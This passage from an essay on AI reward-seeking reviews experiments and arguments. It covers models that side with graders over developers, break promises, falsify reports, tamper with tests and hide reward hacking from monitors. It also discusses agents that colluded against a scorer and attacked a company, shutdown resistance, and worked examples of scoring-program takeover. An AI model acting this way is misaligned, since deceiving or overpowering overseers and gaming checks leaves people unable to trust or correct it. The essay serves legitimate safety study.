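On programming style, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the researchers set two of those other parties against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read in the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and mixed on the other two.

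Style is a weak test of motive, because a model gives up almost nothing by switching from double to single quotation marks. The researchers also tested whether the model would choose honesty or finishing a task. The model needed a certain tool to complete a programming task, but to get the necessary permission it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

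| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

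The late checkpoint broke its promise almost 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its word in 91% of attempts, even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The 9% rate of broken promises is not reassuring given the earlier 87%, even though an honest model would also have kept its word in this condition.

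This is strong evidence for Premise 2, because the model had beliefs about its grader and those beliefs controlled what it did. It is also some evidence for Premise 1, at least within a single task. The late checkpoint changed its actions when it learned something new about what earns reward, rather than just repeating actions that had earned reward in the past. It behaved more like the robot in the last section that looks for the button after someone has moved it than the one that presses a button out of habit.

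The evidence for Premise 3 is less direct. The model put the grader's preferences above those of its developers, but it did not interfere with the grader. It may value the grader's approval, and it had no way in the experiment to get the signal without that approval. An agent that values approval could still have reason to take control of the person or system that gives it, as would the AI that wants its button pressed. The tasks did not require the patience of Premise 5 or the power of Premise 6.

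### A direct choice between the hint and the instruction

A smaller experiment on the same training run comes closer to Turner's test of whether a model would choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the researchers asked the model for one kind of number, while a stray line in the prompt hinted that a different kind would earn reward. The model could follow the instruction or the hint, but not both.

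The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so whether the line used the word "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when the line presented the number as a cost or a loss, so it was not just following any odd line in its prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers said that doing so would be misaligned and that they did not want it. A warning that people would read its reasoning did not stop it entirely either, and in some cases it treated the warning as a bluff.

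Little was at stake in the choice, however. A wrong number harmed nobody, and a model might reasonably think that the point of a puzzle with a hidden hint is to find the hint. The experiment shows a growing preference for reward under these conditions, but not the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires.

### Does cheating teach a habit or an aim?

Mistakes in the reward could teach an agent either a narrow rule for each mistake or a general aim of getting reward. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. Both models had learned in training to change the tests that scored their programs.

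The researchers gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about programming style. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists was 33 percentage points before the training in cheating and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, and a preference about lists has nothing to do with altering tests. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only a narrow trick, its response to the documents should hardly have changed. It seems to have learned something closer to "find out what the grader wants and do it". This supports Christiano's claim, against Turner, that frequent mistakes in the reward favour an agent that aims at reward.

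The small change in Kimi K2.5 shows that cheating does not always generalise that broadly. Redwood's researchers had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to another company's model.

Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour made it misbehave in unrelated situations too. This is dangerous in itself, but it is weaker evidence for the argument about reward, because a model that becomes generally ill-behaved may be aiming at something other than its score.

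Frequent cheating may not be necessary either. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied o3's written reasoning over part of the same training run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the scenario a task describes, such as how a hidden program will score the answer. Metagaming became more common during training in tests of both good behaviour and ability, including where the reasoning stayed about the same length. On the tests of good behaviour, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of this training used tasks of that kind.

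Over the same period, Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks. They also ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the model and found no sign of a villainous character. Unless they overlooked much cheating, rewarded cheating can't be the main reason o3 came to think about graders. Cohen's explanation, that constantly facing unfamiliar tasks teaches an agent to work out what earns reward, fits better.

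Written reasoning is difficult to interpret. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, on the discussion site LessWrong, re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya take them to show. This objection applies less to the experiment with two copies, because that experiment measures what a model does and would give the same result if the model wrote down no reasoning.

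Other evidence comes from inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings that Anthropic published about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, when researchers artificially altered the network's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward in training. Premise 2 therefore seems to hold for some recent models even when their written reasoning shows no sign of it.

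### Reward as an end or as a means

None of these experiments shows why a model follows its grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might want something else, such as keeping its present aims, and please the grader because a low score could lead developers to retrain it. In both cases the model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change, so the two-copy experiment gives the same result. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not separate these two motives.

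Only the first kind of model satisfies Premise 3. The second resembles Turner's robot, which guards its button so that it can keep tidying. A model of this second kind would stop pleasing the grader once the grader could no longer affect it. A developer would want to know which kind it had, though how dangerous each would be is a separate question.

Readers of the toy experiment disagreed about whether its results could settle this. One argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not follow such an obvious hint, because it would be revealing its untrustworthiness for a trivial reward, so the late checkpoint probably did want the reward itself. One of the experimenters replied that nothing had yet penalised the model for looking untrustworthy and that developers rarely respond to a small cheat with heavy retraining, so a model with a hidden aim would have little to lose. The usual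 test would be to offer the model a tempting chance to reveal itself, but this model made so many layers of guesses about what its testers wanted that almost any reading of its motives was possible.

The first reader's argument is reasonable for a careful planner, but the experimenter doubted that this model could pursue a secret goal coherently over a long period. The reply still shows why the evidence is inconclusive. Both kinds of model had little to lose by following the hint, so seeing a model follow it does little to distinguish them.

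The two-copy experiment has other limits. It used mostly short, simple programming tasks, and the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap between two copies of another model might mean only that the documents had not changed the copies' beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise act.

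### After safety training

The checkpoints in these experiments were not the product that people used. OpenAI gave o3 further training in good behaviour before releasing it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model. The results differed sharply between tests:

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
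| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In a third test, an impossible programming task, reasoning about grading fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Such reasoning was rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though those came from a different model.

The improvement on the logs could mean that o3 came to care about honest records, that it learned that developers reward them, or that it stopped writing down what it was thinking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not yet know which explanation was right.

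Google has evidence that a model can learn not to mention its reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The run was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the answers rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. If the signs in the answers are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a similar run without this pressure, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

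The newest models may cheat less. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. By December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) was covering a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good for users, but it does not show that the models care less about their graders, because a reward-seeker will also cheat less if developers catch and penalise more cheating.

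The trouble has not always stayed inside a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had worked together against an automated scorer and attacked an outside company in the process. The incident is relevant to Premise 4, because the agents achieved together what none could have managed alone, and to the harm in Premise 6. It fits Premise 3 less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that valued only its own reward would do this only if it had some reason to expect a benefit.

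### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Four years earlier he had argued with Turner about slightly wrong rewards. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) described the lectures as a "three-year alarm bell" about AI outsmarting human control.

The lectures connect the experiments to the later premises. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said AI systems can notice when they are in a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. He also described how a capable system might resist shutdown by recruiting human allies, setting groups with conflicting goals against each other, and leaving the public unsure whether an AI, a company or a government was to blame. This is a more concrete account of Premise 6 than Bostrom's "decisive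 strategic advantage", because an AI that could keep people from acting together would not need to be stronger than all of them combined.

Christiano also thinks that today's remedies will eventually stop working. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he did not give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent system. A better grader makes it harder for a model to earn reward without doing the work, but a model that aims at the grader's approval will still have that aim. It may eventually become better at fooling the grader than people are at improving the grader.

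He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview, he also put the chance that an AI strong enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year at about one in three, if nobody slowed development down. If only such an AI could take over, the two estimates together imply about a 30% chance that it would do so if it existed.

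That 30% is a judgement about what a very powerful model would aim at and whether people could stop it. The experiments on o3 and gpt-oss-120b support part of it by showing that training can make a model put pleasing its grader above doing what its developers want. But the models in those experiments had minutes of work to do and no realistic way to seize anything, so Christiano's step from pleasing a grader to overpowering one still depends on his view of how such models will develop.

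## A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode

Christiano's step from pleasing a grader to overpowering it is harder to justify if the model stops caring once it has its grade. If a language model wants reward, Premises 1 to 3 hold, but whether Premises 5 and 6 hold depends on which reward it wants. It might want reward for its next action, for its current task, or for everything it and its copies will ever do.

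### What an episode is

Developers train language models in episodes. An episode is one bounded attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug, and it ends once the grader has scored it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the end of an episode as the point beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without being penalised in training. If a developer trains a model from January to June, training cannot penalise it for ignoring what happens in August, so no episode can last longer than six months, and most are far shorter.

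An episode in this sense may not match what the engineers call an episode. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could either take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The engineers treated each day as an episode. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the point, but some agents trained by Q-learning gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. According to Carlsmith, this happens because Q-learning tracks the average reward that has come with each action. An agent that usually gives its points away also usually receives 10 from the day before, so giving has a high average reward.

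### Four things a model might want

Carlsmith calls a model a reward-on-the-episode seeker if it understands how its training works and values doing well in the grading for its own sake. He compares it to an engineer who cares about performance reviews rather than about making good widgets. Training on short tasks directly encourages a model to want reward only for the task at hand, although people often assume that such a model would want as much reward as possible for ever, as Bostrom's machine does.

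Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen, argues that reward-seeking is only one of several similar aims that training could produce. Mallen calls a model a fitness-seeker if it wants its present way of thinking to survive selection by training and developers, or wants something that leads almost directly to that, such as reward. The table compares three fitness-seekers with a schemer, which Carlsmith defines as a model that earns reward in training to gain power later.

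| Model | What it wants | How far ahead it looks | What it does if offered control of the reward process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high return for its present action | As far as later rewards count towards that action | Accepts if this raises the present action's return |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high reward for the present episode | To the end of the episode | Sets its reward to the maximum, even if developers will then retire it |
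| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the one doing the work once people use the model | Through the period of use | Declines while developers could still remove it |
| Schemer | Some long-term result that requires power | Years or decades | Declines if accepting would spoil a better chance later |

These are idealised types, and Mallen expects real models to have mixed motives.

### One coding model with three horizons

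Suppose a coding model works in episodes of 20 actions. A program scores each action separately, and honest work scores 0.6 per action. The model discovers that it could alter the scoring program. Getting access would take two actions, which would score 0, and every later action in the episode would score 1. Developers would notice after the episode and retire the model.

With a one-action horizon, the model keeps working because working pays 0.6 and the first step towards access pays 0. It would alter its score only if it could do so in a single action that paid more than 0.6.

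With a one-episode horizon, working yields 20 × 0.6 = 12 and altering the program yields 18 × 1 = 18, so the model alters the program. Being retired later doesn't affect this choice. If it discovered the opportunity with fewer than five actions left, it would go on working, because it would have too little time to recover the reward it would lose by altering the program.

With an unlimited horizon, the model also counts reward from later episodes. If it expects 1,000 more, each worth 12, then altering the program gains 6 but loses 12,000 if developers catch it. Even if they caught only one alteration in a thousand, the model would refuse, because the expected loss of 12 would still exceed the gain. But it would consider a plan to take permanent control of the scoring and receive 20 per episode. If it could prepare without losing reward, and failure meant retirement, the plan would be worth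 trying once its chance of success exceeded 12/20, or 60%.

Of the three models, only the one with the unlimited horizon has a reason to spend many episodes preparing a takeover. But developers who checked only for altered scores would catch the one-episode model and might conclude that the other two were safe.

The one-action model leaves the program alone only because each action is scored separately. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode, and Mallen points out that every action then has the same return. The steps towards access would also receive that return, so a model that cared only about the return of its present action would alter the program too.

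### Why training cannot tell the motives apart

If the scoring program were secure, all three versions would simply do the work. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why very different motives can earn the same reward. It places them along a chain of causes, which in simplified form is:

action → tests passed → reward → the motive gains influence → the motive guides the model in use → long-term results

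A model whose goal comes late in the chain also has a reason to bring about the earlier steps. For example, a model that aims to fill the world with paperclips has a reason to want people to use it. It must therefore get through training with its goal intact, which requires earning reward by passing tests.

Suppose ten tests check a program and two of the tests are wrong. A model that writes what the developer intended passes eight. A reward-seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer can all work out what the faulty tests expect, supply it and pass all ten. So can a model with no general aim, only a patchwork of narrow habits, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, if one of those habits is copying out the answers to faulty tests. All four receive the same reward, and training favours them over the model that does what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a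 model opposite beliefs because its ordinary behaviour could not reveal its motive.

Reward does not determine which of these four motives an agent develops, so other influences must. Unfamiliar tasks favour a general aim over a kludge of separate habits, as they did for Cohen's game-playing agent. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, the agent may need only one habit for each.

A schemer has to remember that it wants reward only as a means to something else, and check whether it is time to stop pursuing reward. Training might never require this extra reasoning, and the model could then lose it and come to want reward for its own sake. But a huge number of long-term aims would lead to scheming, so training might easily produce one of them. Carlsmith answers that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming aims for every non-scheming one, a hundred training updates that each halved the remaining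 possibilities could cancel that advantage. This works only if schemers do slightly worse in training, perhaps because their extra reasoning takes time. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, has goals, understands its situation and has been through standard training.

Mallen and Shlegeris allow that training may not find a motive that earns the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. A model may also give up a cheat after a few early penalties and never discover a subtler version that would have worked. An intended motive can therefore survive even when the grader has faults.

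### Why a short horizon limits the danger

If no takeover will be possible for at least six months, a model whose episode ends today gains nothing by preparing one. Carlsmith adds that it would even report another AI's plot if doing so earned reward before the episode ended. A schemer, by contrast, might start preparing at once by hiding a flaw in a company's code to exploit later. An agent that discounts future reward still gives it some weight, but this model gives no weight to reward after the episode. Premise 5 therefore fails for this model when a takeover would take longer than the episode.

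The model also has little reason to expand. If its task ends this afternoon, it doesn't need to guard against a comet, as an agent that wants a million years of reward would. If the highest possible score is 1, people can give the model a 1 using almost no resources. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, concludes that many fitness-seekers would take few resources to satisfy. This weakens Premise 6, because they could get what they want while people stayed in charge.

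Copies of such a model don't share a goal either, because each seeks reward only for its own episode. If developers use one copy to monitor another, the monitor has no obvious reason to hide the other's misbehaviour, whereas schemers with the same long-term aim would have a reason to protect each other.

It should also be easier to detect. Carlsmith proposes an "honest test", in which developers give the model real control of its reward process in a setting they can contain, and watch what it does. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the reward, because it doesn't care what the developers learn. It should reveal its abilities for the same reason. If developers offer full reward for hacking a computer to make a blue banana appear on the screen, the model gains nothing by pretending that it can't, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose to hide its abilities.

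The honest test works only if the model believes the offer. Mallen points out that the model may expect developers to interrupt as soon as it misbehaves and then train the behaviour away. It would be harder to convince if developers had deceived it in other tests.

Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are fairly likely to behave in deployment much as they did in training. A model that put in less effort whenever it believed training was over would lose reward each time it was wrong, so training gives it some reason to act as if a grader might always be watching. This makes a takeover less likely, but the model would still do good work only where someone might check it.

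Mallen considers such work the main near-term danger from fitness-seekers. A benchmark can show whether a new method makes AI more capable, but it is much harder to check whether a safety plan is sound. Developers could therefore make faster progress on capabilities while their safety research only looks convincing. This could seriously harm people even if the AI never tried to control its reward. Carlsmith still thinks a schemer would be worse. He compares the reward-seeker's work to software designed to impress a non-technical supervisor, and the schemer's to software designed to embezzle from the company.

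### How a takeover could fit into one episode

A model fixing one bug probably has too little time to overpower anyone before the grader scores its work. But developers also want models that can run long projects, and may train them on long episodes for that purpose. According to Mallen, a model that regarded its whole period of use as a single episode could have enough time for a takeover.

"Reward for this episode" is also ambiguous. It can mean reward that arrives before the episode ends, or reward that someone records for the episode at any time. A model that wants the second kind still cares about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants a certain number in a database never to be edited. It would have a reason to guard that database indefinitely, as the magic-box agent guards its camera.

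Developers could encourage a model to care about what happens after the current episode by correcting old scores. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model that bribes an employee to change its reward. If people found out later, they would probably give it a large negative reward retroactively. This would discourage bribery, but it would also teach the model that its score can change after the task ends.

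Rewards that arrive late could also help short-lived copies to cooperate. Suppose a takeover needs a thousand episodes, and the copy that completes it promises to record a perfect score for every copy that helped. After the takeover, that copy gains nothing by keeping its promise, and each helper would prefer the others to take the risks. Mallen takes little comfort from these obstacles, because rewarding the helpers would take so few resources that even a slight tendency to honour such deals might be enough for the copies to cooperate. Other people or AIs could make similar offers to turn the model against its developers.

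A model that can take over may have little reason to if people will give it the reward anyway. If it expects a 95% chance of full reward from them and nothing otherwise, a takeover is only worthwhile if it has a better than 95% chance of securing the full reward. Mallen is also somewhat sceptical that such a modest aim would lead directly to world conquest, but he expects that a sufficiently capable model would eventually find force more reliable than people's continued cooperation. This is plausible if the model cares about a reward record for years, but much less so if it needs a good score by this afternoon.

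### From one episode to all of them

A model might also begin to care about more than its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) points out that people usually refer to all copies of a model by one name. A model that learned to think of itself this way might want reward for every copy, which would give it long-term aims and make it, in effect, a schemer. This might also explain why some of OpenAI's agents put the group ahead of their own tasks.

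Training can discourage this wider aim when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats in one episode, and in the next a grader rewards it for an honest account of what it did. A model that cares only about the current episode confesses, but one that also cares about future episodes may lie to stop developers from closing the loophole, and so score lower. Training could then narrow the model's aim, or it could teach the model to confess now to protect its wider aim. Most current training has few such interactions, so it does little to favour either aim.

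If a model in the near future seeks reward, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that it cares only about the present episode. It gives a 25% chance that the model wants reward beyond the episode and hides this aim to protect it, and a 20% chance that it wants such reward but does not protect the aim. These figures are subjective judgements. A reward-seeker that cares only about the present episode differs from one that looks beyond it only in whose reward it counts, so a small change in the network might turn one into the other.

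The change could also happen after developers have finished their tests, so a model that passed every test before release could still become dangerous. If one copy adopts a long-term aim during an unusually ambitious task, it may pass the aim on through shared notes or memory. A copy that wants only its present reward has less reason to spread its own aim, so the long-term aim may prevail. As an example of a trait spreading this way, Mallen cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls such spread the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future.

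### Discarding the models that get caught

Developers who catch a reward-seeker will probably try to replace it. Suppose their training is equally likely to produce any of ten models: six reward-seekers, three influence-seekers and one that wants what the developers intended. An honest test exposes the six reward-seekers. If the developers discard those and choose at random from the other four, the chance of getting the well-meaning model rises from 10% to 25%, but the chance of getting an influence-seeker rises from 30% to 75%.

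The result depends on how common influence-seekers were to begin with, which nobody knows. Mallen thinks training could produce them about as easily as reward-seekers. During training, high reward nearly always helps a motive survive, so a model could learn to want either the reward or the survival. An honest test may be the first time that taking the reward would lead to the motive's removal.

Training a model against the test could be worse than discarding the model. It might stop wanting to control its reward, or it might only learn to distrust the offer. An influence-seeker that passes could behave well as long as developers can replace it. Mallen worries about what it would do once it could take power securely, because nobody could remove it after that.

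### When there is no reward to seek

Developers may never train on a customer's conversation, and then the model has no reward to earn. A reward-seeker might still act as though there were one, by imagining the most likely way it could be in training. Or it might give more weight to its other motives as it became more confident that nobody would grade it. If those motives were good, it might do more honest work than it did under a grader. If they also included a weak desire for long-term power, that desire would have more influence.

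Mallen thinks the model's behaviour would be hardest to predict if it had strong evidence that no reward existed. It might then reconsider its goals. Concepts such as "reward" and "return" offer little guidance outside a graded task, for example when a model is deciding what to do with complete control of its own reward process, or with the stars. The goals it settled on might have nothing to do with reward, in which case Premise 3 would no longer hold. The model could still be dangerous, but people could no longer predict its behaviour from what they knew about its grader.
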